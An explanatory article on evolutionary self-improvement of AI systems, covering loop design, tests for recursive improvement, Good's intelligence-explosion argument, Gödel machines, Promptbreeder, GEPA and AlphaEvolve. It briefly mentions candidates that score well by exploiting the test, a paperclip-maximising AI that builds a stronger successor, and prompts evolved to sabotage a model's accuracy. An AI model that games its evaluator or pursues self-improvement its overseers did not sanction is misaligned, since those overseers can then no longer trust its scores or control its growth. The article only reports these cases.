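# Evolutionary self-improvement of AI systems and their training infrastructure

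## What an evolutionary loop is, and what would make it recursive

Evolutionary self-improvement is a method of improving AI systems by repeated trial and selection. A program makes altered copies of some part of an AI system, tests each copy automatically, keeps the ones that score well, and makes the next altered copies from those. The part may be the written instructions that a model receives (its prompt), the low-level code that trains it, its learning algorithm, or the program that lets it act as an agent. A large language model, the kind of trained text predictor behind chatbots, usually writes the altered copies.

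An evolutionary loop is any repeated cycle that combines three processes from biology: variation, selection and inheritance. Variation produces candidates that differ from one another. Selection keeps some and drops the rest. Inheritance builds new candidates from the survivors, so their useful changes carry forward.

### A small loop, run by hand

In a made-up example, an engineer wants a better prompt for a model that solves arithmetic word problems. Each prompt's score is the number of problems the model solves out of 100. Each round, the loop produces two altered prompts and keeps the two highest-scoring prompts found so far.

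| Round | Altered prompts and scores | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A: 40 | A |
| 1 | B (from A): 46; C (from A): 37 | B, A |
| 2 | D (from B): 44; E (from A): 43 | B, D |
| 3 | F (from B): 45; G (from D): 53 | G, B |
| 4 | H (from G): 58; I (from B): 47 | H, G |

Prompt H includes the edits made in B, D and G as well as its own, and these four modest edits together raised the score by 18 points. D scored lower than its parent B, so a loop that kept only the single best prompt would have dropped D and never reached G.

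The final score can overstate how good the winning prompt is, because picking the top scorer selects for luck as well as quality. If nine equally good prompts each solved half of such problems in the long run, and each were tested on its own random draw of 100, the best of the nine would still score about 57 on average. The remedy is a held-out test, a set of cases that the loop never uses, kept only to check whether a gain is real.

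### The parts of a modern loop

The mutation operator is whatever produces the changed copy. Classical evolutionary programs altered their candidates at random, which works badly on code because most random edits break it. A language model can write an edit that at least runs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Evolution through Large Models, a method from Joel Lehman and colleagues, with using code-trained models as "intelligent mutation operators". In practice the operator is the model plus a prompt, so changing the prompt changes the operator. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) used four prompts, which asked for progressively larger changes to the parent, and picked among them at random.

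The evaluator is the automatic test that scores each candidate, and the archive is the stored population of past candidates from which new parents come. *RankEvolve* (2026), for example, evolves the programs search engines use to find documents. It randomly chooses one of three ways to pick a parent: any program in the current group, one from an elite archive, or one drawn in proportion to performance. The language model receives this parent, some of the best programs and some random ones, all with their detailed results, and proposes an edit as a passage to find and its replacement. The evaluator then runs the new program on test collections and scores it as 0.8 times average recall (the share of relevant documents found in the first 100 results) plus 0.2 times a measure of how well it orders the top ten.

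Those weights determine which changes selection favors. A program that gains five points of recall but loses ten points of ordering scores two points higher overall. The evaluator also records how long each search takes, but the score doesn't include this time, so selection doesn't directly favor faster programs.

The loop also needs a search strategy for choosing which past candidates to show the model next and what kind of change to request. Designers usually fix this strategy in advance, though *EvoX* (2026) describes a system that adapts it during the run.

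When the candidate is an AI agent, it has two layers. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ). θ is the base model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and Σ is the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. Changing the scaffold is typically faster and easier to undo than changing the parameters, so most loops evolve the scaffold and leave the base model alone.

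Evaluation tends to take the most compute. Testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N runs, so even the toy loop above needed 900 attempts at a word problem. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that writes several altered versions of a coding agent, reads the code of each, and combines the compatible parts into one successor without using task scores. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering work, the agent rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, close to the 86.7% and 88.3% reached by two loops that did use scores. ELITE still needed some form of selection. It rejected versions that failed basic checks, such as whether the program runs, and performance collapsed without that filter.

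### Planning and blind search

Planning means choosing an action by predicting its consequences several steps ahead. An extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes how AIXI looks for the sequence of future actions with the highest predicted reward up to some horizon, takes the first action in that sequence, and then repeats the whole calculation.

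Blind search, at the other end, generates variations without knowledge of which will succeed. The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the classic account in 1960 under the name "blind variation and selective retention". He argued that creative thought and other ways of gaining knowledge work by producing trial ideas and keeping the ones that turn out well. Blind variations need not be random, and a later review, *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), emphasizes that Campbell never required them to be. A chemist who tests every compound on a shelf in alphabetical order is searching methodically but blindly, because the alphabet has no bearing on which compound works.

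The same review quantifies blindness with a variable v, which measures how much the searcher knows about a variation's usefulness before trying it, from 0 for ignorance to 1 for full expertise. A mathematician applying the quadratic formula has v = 1, and someone making an educated guess has v near 0.5. A language model proposing an edit falls somewhere between 0 and 1. Its training on a great deal of code and advice makes its edits better than chance, but it can't predict reliably which ones will help, so the loop still needs an evaluator.

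Foresight also varies in how far ahead it extends. A model may guess that an edit will raise the next score, but it would have to look further ahead to choose an edit that lowers the next score for the sake of what it makes possible later. In the toy example, a planner could have written D on purpose as a step towards G, whereas the loop kept D only because it happened to rank second. A loop and its parts can also differ in foresight, since a coding agent may plan an edit in detail inside a loop that uses only the current scores.

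Critics of Campbell objected that what creative people know plainly guides their ideas. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, reply that a process that regularly meets some standard does so by selection or by prior guidance, because luck does not explain a regularity. They argue that the prior guidance, unless it arose by luck, came from earlier selection. Applied to language models, the argument would imply that a model's skill at making useful edits is the stored result of past selection. That is a stretch if selection means keeping and discarding whole candidates, because training adjusts a model's parameters gradually. But the argument does explain why skilled guessing is not enough to show planning, since the skill may reflect what worked before, with no forecast of what a particular edit will lead to.

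### A better product, a better improver, and gains that build

An evolutionary loop can raise its best score for months without getting better at raising it. Claims about self-improving AI often conflate three things that need to be tested with separate comparisons: that the loop improves a product, that it improves the improver (the part that produces changes), and that successive gains persist or grow.

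**The loop improves a product.** The test is to run the starting and final versions of the product on held-out cases with equal resources. Most successful loops can pass this test, but it doesn't measure whether the improver got better. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a language model repeatedly revises a package of robot skills while its own parameters, prompts and tools stay fixed. The paper describes this as recursion "over the artifact, not over the author". *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It classes the search in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving algorithms, as task solving because the search optimises a program and not the agent that writes programs.

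**The loop improves the improver.** Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, separate the two kinds of change with a pair of equations, here in slightly simplified notation:

xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, Dₜ; φₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

The learner x is whatever does the task, D is the experience from round t, and φ is the improver. In the upper equation, the current improver uses this experience to produce a better learner. In the lower equation, the experience also changes the improver. If φ never changes, the process is ordinary learning, however long it runs.

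A changed improver may be no better than the old one, or worse. The way to test it is to run both improvers with the same starting system, the same budget and fresh tasks, then compare their results. In the toy example, both would start from prompt A with eight attempts. If the old one averaged 58 on held-out problems over many repeats and the new one averaged 66, the new improver would be better. Starting the new one from H would spoil the comparison, because a higher score could then come from the better starting point instead of a better method. Han and colleagues reserve the top level of their evidence scale for results with shared starting points, matched budgets and independent tests.

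Improvement is recursive when each gain makes the system better at producing later gains. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) describes this requirement as getting "better at getting better". Successfully replacing the improver once shows that the new one is better, but people may have designed it, or a fixed outer program may have found it. For the loop to be recursive, the improved improver has to help make the next one.

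*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a usable test for recursive improvement. It compares each successor with the system that produced it on how well they make improvements. The successor passes if it achieves a comparable further gain with strictly less work, or a larger gain with the same resources. The improvement counts as recursive only if successors keep passing for several generations. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) add a control for what the improver has learned. They would have it revise itself twice, once with that knowledge and once without. The successor made with the knowledge must beat both the one made without it and their parent.

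These comparisons are more informative than a plot of scores over time. Suppose the first gain is 6 points and every later gain is r times the one before. The total never exceeds 12 points if r = 0.5, and it approaches 60 if r = 0.9. At r = 1 the gains stay constant, and above 1 they grow. But r depends on both the quality of the improver and the difficulty of the remaining improvements. A much better improver can still produce smaller gains if the easy ones are gone, and a fixed improver can produce growing gains for a while if it happens to reach easier improvements. Comparing successor and producer on the same task avoids confusing these two factors. It also allows for recursive improvement that is real but slow.

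### From Good's argument to the Gödel machine

The idea that machines could design successively better machines is usually traced to the mathematician I. J. Good, writing in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

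The weak step in Good's argument is the one from "could design better machines" to an explosion. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, quotes the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and notes that many people have questioned Good's reasoning. He treats the issue as one of returns on reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability a system gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. Good's premises do not fix that rate, which is the r of the example above. The argument also does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads it as a feedback process in technology that could run through a mixture of AI agents, human researchers, automatic tests and computers.

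An early attempt at such a system was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed in the early 1980s. It generated and modified its own problem-solving rules, but Ren, Chen and colleagues recount that it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and prune unproductive rules, so Lenat was in effect the evaluator. In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed evolving the learning procedure along with the solutions it finds. His 2003 Gödel machine went much further by removing trial and error from the decision to change.

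A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms are statements the machine takes as given about its hardware, initial code, environment and the reward it should maximise. The searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected reward over the rest of the machine's life than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

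A Gödel machine that leaves its code alone can keep searching for something better, so its proof must also show that waiting would not yield a higher expected reward. Because the reward covers the rest of the machine's life, the proof has to account for every later self-modification that the present one affects. An evolutionary loop tries a change and looks at the result, whereas a Gödel machine makes a change only after proving that the expected reward is higher with it.

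Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must miss some useful improvements because it cannot prove that they help. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and a real machine also lacks the time and memory for some proofs. Schmidhuber replies that the machine only needs to determine which option has the higher reward, not calculate exact rewards. He adds that some proofs should be easy, since doubling the speed of a subroutine is plainly worthwhile if the change takes negligible resources.

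That reply covers changes that leave behaviour the same and make it more efficient, but it applies much less to the changes people want to make to a modern agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code, gives the example of adding a tool. Whether a tool helps or harms performance depends on how the base model was trained and on the task. A proof would need axioms that capture how a huge trained network behaves on work nobody has specified in advance, and no one has such axioms. Running the changed agent on a benchmark takes hours but does measure its performance, so Zhang and colleagues replace proof with testing.

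A proof that a change is useful would cover the machine's whole future, whereas a benchmark covers only a sample of present tasks and doesn't show whether the change will help the machine make later improvements. A candidate can also score well by luck or by exploiting the test without doing the task. And a search guided by scores can get stuck where every small edit lowers the score, which is one reason to keep an archive.

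The loop no longer needs a component that predicts where its changes will lead. Arguments about the risks of AI often assume one. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), for example, describes an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and which builds a better AI because it foresees that the better AI would serve that goal more efficiently. If recursive improvement depends on such foresight, limits on planning also limit self-improvement. Could variation and selection produce recursive improvement without a planner?

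## Promptbreeder: evolving prompts and the instructions that change them

Promptbreeder evolves two kinds of text. A task-prompt tells a language model how to answer a question, and a mutation-prompt tells the same model how to rewrite a task-prompt. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the system in *Promptbreeder* (2023) and called it self-referential because the model also rewrites the mutation-prompts. If better mutation-prompts spread through the population, selection will have improved how the system rewrites task-prompts without anyone planning the change.

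### How one round works

Each unit in the population holds two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model reads the first task-prompt with a question and writes out its working. It then reads that working with the second task-prompt and gives a final answer. In some runs, a unit also stores a few worked examples, which the model sees before each question.

A person supplies a short description of the problem, such as "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral" for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The program joins the description to a mutation-prompt and a "thinking style", each drawn at random from a hand-written list, and the model's reply becomes a starting task-prompt. In one example, the thinking style was "Let's think step by step", the mutation-prompt was "Change this instruction to make it more fun", and the model replied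 "Make up a systematic answer that makes you look quite clever".

The loop then repeats four steps:

1. Draw two units at random.
2. Score each on a random batch of 100 training questions.
3. Copy the higher-scoring unit and mutate the copy.
4. Overwrite the lower-scoring unit with the mutated copy.

The standard mutation changes the task-prompt P according to the mutation-prompt M, and hypermutation changes M according to a further instruction H (the plus sign joins two texts):

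P′ = LLM(M + P)

M′ = LLM(H + M)

H is always "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The program immediately uses M′ to rewrite the unit's task-prompt, so the next contest gives some evidence of whether M′ works. But a unit's score depends only on how well it answers questions, so a poor mutation-prompt can survive for many rounds beside a good task-prompt. Biologists call the equivalent effect in genes hitchhiking.

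Fernando and colleagues count nine operators in five classes, although they describe ten procedures:

| Class | What the operators do |
|---|---|
| Direct mutation | Write a new task-prompt from the problem description alone, or rewrite the current one as the mutation-prompt directs |
| Estimation of distribution | Continue a list of the population's prompts, in random order or ranked by score, or a list of past winners from the unit's own lineage |
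| Hypermutation | Write a new mutation-prompt from scratch, or rewrite the current one, then apply it |
| Lamarckian mutation | Infer a new task-prompt from worked answers that came out right |
| Crossover and context shuffling | Bring in a task-prompt from another unit, or replace stored worked examples |

The Lamarckian operator takes its name from the old theory that parents pass on traits they acquire during life. One task-prompt in the paper began "Solve like a pro!" and listed four steps: read carefully, understand, choose wisely, double-check. The model used it to answer two multiple-choice algebra questions. The program then showed the model both workings, described them as a friend's correct answers to some instruction, and asked it to fill in the instruction. The model replaced the slogan with "Break down the question and solve step-by-step" and kept the four steps. One of the two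 workings contained invalid algebra, but the system accepted its answer because the evaluator checks only final answers. A flawed working can therefore help produce a new prompt.

### What evolution added

A typical run had 50 units and lasted 20 to 30 generations, with 50 scorings per generation. Twenty generations involved 100,000 attempts to answer a question. Such a run took about 12 hours and used about 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

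A batch of 100 questions gives a noisy score. If one prompt solves 84% of problems in the long run and another solves 80%, the worse one will score higher in about one comparison in five. Fernando and colleagues accepted this noise because they thought reusing a small fixed set of questions might produce prompts that did worse on new questions.

Promptbreeder used PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023. Its best evolved prompt for GSM8K was just the word "SOLUTION" and a stray quotation mark, which a person reasoning about arithmetic would be unlikely to choose. It scored 83.9% on test questions, against 80.2% for a prompt from OPRO, a rival method of the same year, and 66.5% for the standard "Let's think step by step". On ETHOS, a dataset for detecting hate speech, a pair of long evolved prompts scored 89%, against 80% for a one-line prompt written by hand. PaLM 2-L is now long out of date,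 and GSM8K is too easy to tell strong models apart.

The conference version, *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2024), adds a comparison that makes evolution look less important. The researchers generated 2,000 starting prompts in the usual way, about as many as a full run scores, and never evolved them. They also tested the plain problem description, using it for both task-prompts.

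| Dataset | Problem description only (%) | 2,000 starting prompts, no evolution (%) | Promptbreeder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 84.0 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| SingleEq | 94.7 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| AddSub | 87.8 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| SVAMP | 86.0 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| StrategyQA | 15.9 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 85.3 | 81.9 | 85.4 |
| AQuA-RAT | 59.4 | 57.9 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 60.1 | 65.5 | 83.9 |

On seven of the eight datasets, evolution added 0.3 to 4.3 points to what a large batch of varied prompts could already reach. On the eighth, GSM8K, it added 18.4 points. The plain description did almost as well as the evolved prompts on AddSub and CommonsenseQA. The CommonsenseQA description wrongly described the questions as math word problems, and the mistake remained in the evolved prompts.

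Accuracy on GSM8K still depended heavily on the human-written description. When the researchers replaced it with "Write a poem", evolution raised accuracy from 33.8% to 57.7% after 2,500 scorings. With "Write some text", accuracy rose from 57.5% to 66.6%, using the task-prompts "frstpart" and "few it eomt". Both results were far below the 83.9% reached with the original description.

### Did the mutation-prompts get better?

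Fernando and colleagues tested the self-referential parts by removing them one at a time. They used small runs, with 10 units and 200 scorings, and compared the population's mean score over the whole run with that of the full system. Averaging their figures over eight datasets gives:

| Component removed | Average change (points) | Datasets where the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Initial re-description of the problem | −8.7 | 8 of 8 |
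| Lamarckian mutation | −3.6 | 8 of 8 |
| Hypermutation | −3.3 | 7 of 8 |
| Random choice of starting mutation-prompts | −1.5 | 4 of 8 |

The initial re-description turns one problem description into many different task-prompts. Without it, every unit starts with the same text, and selection has almost nothing to choose between. The measure also favors this step, because a mean over a short run fully counts any early benefit, while a better mutation-prompt helps only later, through the task-prompts it produces. These runs may therefore understate how much hypermutation would help in a longer run. Still, the results from the 2,000 unevolved prompts also suggest that most of the benefit comes from initial variety.

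The figure for hypermutation depends heavily on one dataset. Removing hypermutation lowered the score by 16.4 points on StrategyQA and by an average of 1.5 points on the other seven datasets.

The 2023 preprint reports a further test on ETHOS in which Fernando and colleagues replaced the problem description with "Solve the Problem". The full system reached 81.6%, compared with 64.6% without Lamarckian mutation. The gap makes sense because the description no longer mentioned hate speech, so the correct workings were the best remaining clue to the task.

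Fernando and colleagues also measured how often each operator produced a task-prompt that beat its parent on GSM8K. The rate was 42% for writing a new mutation-prompt from scratch, 23% for rewriting the existing mutation-prompt, 12% for direct mutation and 6.3% for Lamarckian mutation. They take the high rates for hypermutation, which covers the first two, as support for self-referential improvement. The 42% is weak support, because that operator combines the problem description with a random thinking style and does not use the unit's current mutation-prompt, so it cannot build on earlier progress in mutation-prompts. Only the operator that rewrites the existing mutation-prompt can do so. Success rates are also a poor guide to an operator's value, since Lamarckian mutation had the lowest rate but removing it lowered scores on every dataset.

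In the GSM8K run, at least, selection mostly picked out good mutation-prompts that people had already supplied. The most successful one, "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", improved a task-prompt 24% of the time. Apart from the spelling, it is the same as H, the fixed instruction that the researchers wrote for hypermutation. The second best, a longer instruction to break the text into short, simple sentences, seems to be new. The third best, about explaining the instruction to a child as a really good teacher would, nearly repeats an entry in the researchers' hand-written starting list.

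Fernando and colleagues tested Promptbreeder without hypermutation, but they did not compare the original and evolved mutation-prompts from the same start with the same budget. Their results support the claim that changing the mutation-prompts during a run usually helps a little. They do not show that one generation of mutation-prompts was better than the last at producing the next.

The design also limits how far such a process could go, because H, the contests, the set of operators, the model's weights and the evaluator never change. Fernando and colleagues describe the fixed evaluator as a critical respect in which the algorithm is not self-referential.

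The model also made little use of the scores. The researchers gave PaLM some hand-written prompts with invented scores and measured how closely its new prompts resembled the supposed best one. Reversing the scores made no difference, so the model was apparently ignoring them. It did respond when the list was sorted from worst to best, but mostly by copying the last entries. The researchers therefore kept that order but told the model that the list ran from best to worst, which produced more varied prompts. They warn that other models may behave differently. With PaLM, though, information about what worked affected the search mostly through selection, after the model had written its proposals.

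### From scores to explanations

Other methods of the time kept their mutation instructions fixed. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) describes OPRO, which shows a model its earlier solutions with their scores and has it propose new ones. OPRO's prompts beat human-designed ones by up to 8% on GSM8K. In *EvoPrompt* (2023), a model applies the steps of two classical evolutionary algorithms to prompts, which improved results across 31 datasets.

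These methods depend on a capable model. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tested OPRO with Meta's LLaMA-2 models on GSM8K. With the 70-billion-parameter version, OPRO's prompt scored 28.0%, while "Let's think step by step" scored 39.4% on its own and 48.7% with two worked examples. OPRO helped the smallest version, raising its score from about 24% to 30%, so model size alone does not explain the results.

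The most influential successor is GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which gives the model much more to work with than a score. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start from the observation that an AI system leaves a written record of each attempt: its reasoning, the tools it used and any error messages. A single number discards nearly all of that. In each round, GEPA does the following:

1. It picks a parent from the archive and runs it on a few training tasks, keeping the written records and any comments from the evaluator.
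2. A model reads the current prompt, the records and the scores, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt.
3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few tasks and discards it unless the score improves.
4. If the prompt survives, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the archive.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to how GEPA picks parents. It keeps any prompt that has the best score on at least one validation task, removes those that another prompt matches or beats on every task, and favors prompts that lead on more tasks. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1 to 8 and prompt B solves only tasks 9 and 10. B stays available as a parent despite its poor average, but GEPA picks A four times as often. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, Agrawal and colleagues found that this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when they always evolved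 the top scorer. The top-scorer version found one improvement early and then used up its budget trying to refine it.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights according to the scores of its attempts. Across six benchmarks, Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2% before any optimization, 48.9% after GRPO and 54.9% with GEPA's prompts. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark and GEPA an average of 3,936, about a sixth as many. The paper's headline claim that GEPA uses 35 times fewer attempts comes from one benchmark and counts only the attempts up to GEPA's best prompt. GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks. On the sixth, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME-2025, GRPO reached 38% and GEPA 32%. One plausible reason is that advice in a prompt helps less when the model lacks the necessary skill.

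GEPA's prompts also transferred between models. Prompts evolved for Qwen3 8B raised the scores of GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger OpenAI model, by 9.0 points on average, a larger gain than three rival methods achieved by optimizing for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. So at least some of what GEPA found was useful knowledge about the tasks, rather than a quirk of one model like "SOLUTION".

GEPA lacks the feature that made Promptbreeder self-referential. People wrote the instruction for how the model should reflect, and it stays the same throughout. GEPA is a better improver than Promptbreeder's fixed operators, but that improvement came from its designers and whoever trained the underlying models. Other systems still evolve the improver. AlphaEvolve can evolve its own prompts, and some later coding agents rewrite the code that produces their changes.

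### Prompt evolution on newer models

Newer models need less instruction, which leaves less for prompt evolution to add. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, define the remaining "headroom" as the best score that any wording could reach minus the current score. They ran GEPA on two open reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, starting from a deliberately minimal prompt. On 250 mathematics problems from MATH-500, DeepSeek rose from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen from 82.8% to 90.4%. DeepSeek gained mainly by giving complete answers in a form the evaluator could read, whereas Qwen solved more problems.

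On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, GEPA improved neither model. For Qwen, it returned the prompt it had started with. Agrawal and colleagues had gained 20 points on HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B, but their system had to write its own search queries, and much of the advice in GEPA's evolved prompts was about writing them well. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs to read instead. In a pilot, they also started GEPA from a carefully hand-tuned prompt, and it found nothing better.

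Giummarra and colleagues also estimate the gain that luck alone would give the best of k candidates that are really no better than the original:

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of validation tasks and σ is how much the difference in score varies from task to task. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, GEPA compared nine candidates on 100 tasks, which gives 3.8 points. The winner had gained 1.3 points in validation, and on held-out questions it came out 0.8 points below the baseline. On MATH-500 the validation gain was 6.0 points against an expected 3.4 from luck, and that gain held up. The formula is only a rough guide, since the candidates are not independent of one another.

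Using a stronger model as the mutation operator does not solve this problem. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to write GEPA's changes for an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The agent's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one phase of tasks and to 195 after a second. GEPA had filled it with named lessons about individual tasks, including details that applied only to the examples it had seen. What GEPA learned in the first phase made the agent worse in the second.

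Wording still matters for newer models, even if improving it brings only small gains, because it is still easy to make them worse. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for harmful prompts, it found one that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The prompt still stated the task correctly but added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Given this prompt, the model ended most of its responses with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

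The rest of the scaffold may have more room for improvement. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) applied GEPA to whole agents on Terminal-Bench 2, allowing it to edit code as well as prompts. The best version of one agent included changes to the code that runs its shell commands.

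## AlphaEvolve: faster kernels, chips and data centres for the model behind it

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves computer programs. Google DeepMind had already used it on the code that assigns work in Google's data centres, the design of Google's AI chips, and the training of Gemini, the family of language models that writes AlphaEvolve's edits. Like the prompt-evolving systems, it does not change the weights of its base model, but unlike them it can make the next version of that model cheaper to train. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes this as Gemini optimizing its own training.

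### How the system works

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program and an evaluator that returns one or more scores. Comments in the program mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may edit. The rest stays fixed, so the evaluator can call every version the same way. The starting code must be complete, but it can be as simple as a function that always returns the same number.

Each round works much like one in RankEvolve. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program and some others from its archive, which Novikov and colleagues call a database. A Gemini model then proposes edits to the parent. Its prompt includes the programs' scores and any background the engineer supplied, such as equations or research papers.

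Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt shows an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy and the current one with 86.2%. The model generates an explanation that three blocks of layers are too few, along with changes that double the number and switch to a training method that discourages large weights. The evaluator would then train the new network to test whether these changes improved its accuracy.

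In 2025, AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many proposals quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to contribute occasional better ones. It can also evolve the instructions in its own prompts, which it keeps in a separate database. This feature resembles Promptbreeder's mutation-prompts, and turning it off weakened the results on a matrix problem.

Testing can take a lot of computing time, so the evaluator can run its tests as a cascade, from easy to hard, and drop a candidate as soon as it does badly. Suppose the quick test takes a minute, the full test takes ten hours, and 50 of 1,000 candidates pass the quick one. The cascade then needs about 517 hours of computing instead of 10,000. However, it also drops any program that does poorly on small cases but well on large ones.

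An engineer can have AlphaEvolve optimise several scores even when only one matters. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved the score they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different scores tend to work in different ways, so including them in a prompt leads the model to more varied ideas.

### Keeping different programs alive

The database has to favor good programs without filling up with near-copies of the current best. Its design draws on two older methods, MAP-Elites and island populations.

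MAP-Elites sorts candidates into a grid by their features and keeps the best one in each cell. The system in *KernelFoundry* (2026), which evolves programs for graphics chips, uses a grid of optimization strategies. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of the features for AlphaEvolve. Suppose the best long program takes 8 milliseconds and the best short one takes 11. A new short program that takes 10 replaces the old short one, even though it is slower than the long one. GEPA also protects candidates that are not the best overall, but it selects them by which tasks they solve rather than by how they are built.

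Island populations separate candidate programs by descent. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), which introduced AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch, gives the clearest account of the method. FunSearch runs several populations side by side and builds each prompt from programs on a single island. It periodically ranks the islands by their best program, empties the worse half, and restarts each empty island with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. Between resets, an early leader on one island cannot crowd out a slower but more promising line on another.

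Novikov and colleagues say only that AlphaEvolve's database is inspired by a combination of the two methods, and give no exact rules.

### What changed from FunSearch

FunSearch's best-known result is on cap sets, which are sets of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. FunSearch started from a function that returned a constant and evolved one that built a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known in that dimension. It also evolved rules for packing items into bins, a problem closely related to assigning jobs to machines.

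| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Model proposals per problem | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many AI chips at once |
| Contents of the prompt | Two earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, outputs and background |
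| Scores | One | One or more |

Testing fewer proposals makes slow tests practical. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. At that rate, 5,000 tests would take 500,000 hours, compared with 100 million hours for a million tests.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Ernest Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, calls the drop from millions to thousands "remarkable and unexpected" and asks how it came about. He regards most of the other changes as normal progress from one version to the next. Better models are probably part of the explanation, because a stronger model that also sees scores and error messages makes fewer useless guesses. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a small, fast model and found that their results did not depend much on which one they used, whereas AlphaEvolve does better with stronger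 models.

### The tiling job

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on an AI chip. Google gave AlphaEvolve a kernel that multiplies matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) on Google's own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). This kernel is an important part of training Gemini.

Large matrices don't fit into the small, fast memory next to a chip's arithmetic units. The kernel therefore cuts them into blocks, or tiles. It loads a tile from each input matrix, multiplies the two, adds the result to a tile of the output, and moves on. Tile size matters because moving numbers can take longer than multiplying them. For two square matrices with n rows and tiles with t rows, the kernel loads about

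2n³ / t

numbers in total. With n = 4,096 and t = 128, that is about 1.07 billion, so it fetches every input number 32 times. With t = 512 it fetches each one only 8 times.

Bigger tiles have drawbacks. Three tiles of 512 by 512 take up 16 times as much fast memory as three of 128 by 128, leaving less for other operations. Big tiles can also fit the matrix badly. To cover 600 rows, a kernel needs two tiles of 512, which span 1,024 rows, so about 41% of the rows it processes are padding. With five tiles of 128, which span 640 rows, only about 6% are padding. The best tile size depends on the matrix, the sizes that the chip's multiplication unit handles well, and details of the compiler, which translates code into chip instructions.

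Engineers could choose a tile size by running an automatic search for each new matrix shape, but this interrupts research every time a shape changes. They could also use a heuristic, a rule that takes any shape and returns a tile size. AlphaEvolve evolved this heuristic. Writing one by hand requires deep knowledge of the kernel and the chip and can take months.

Google built the test cases from matrix shapes that people were using with the kernel. It used half in the search, scoring each candidate by how fast the kernel ran on real TPUs with that candidate's tile sizes, and held out the other half for testing. Both halves came from the same users at the same time, so the held-out half tests the rule on new shapes but not on a new generation of chips or a very different kind of model.

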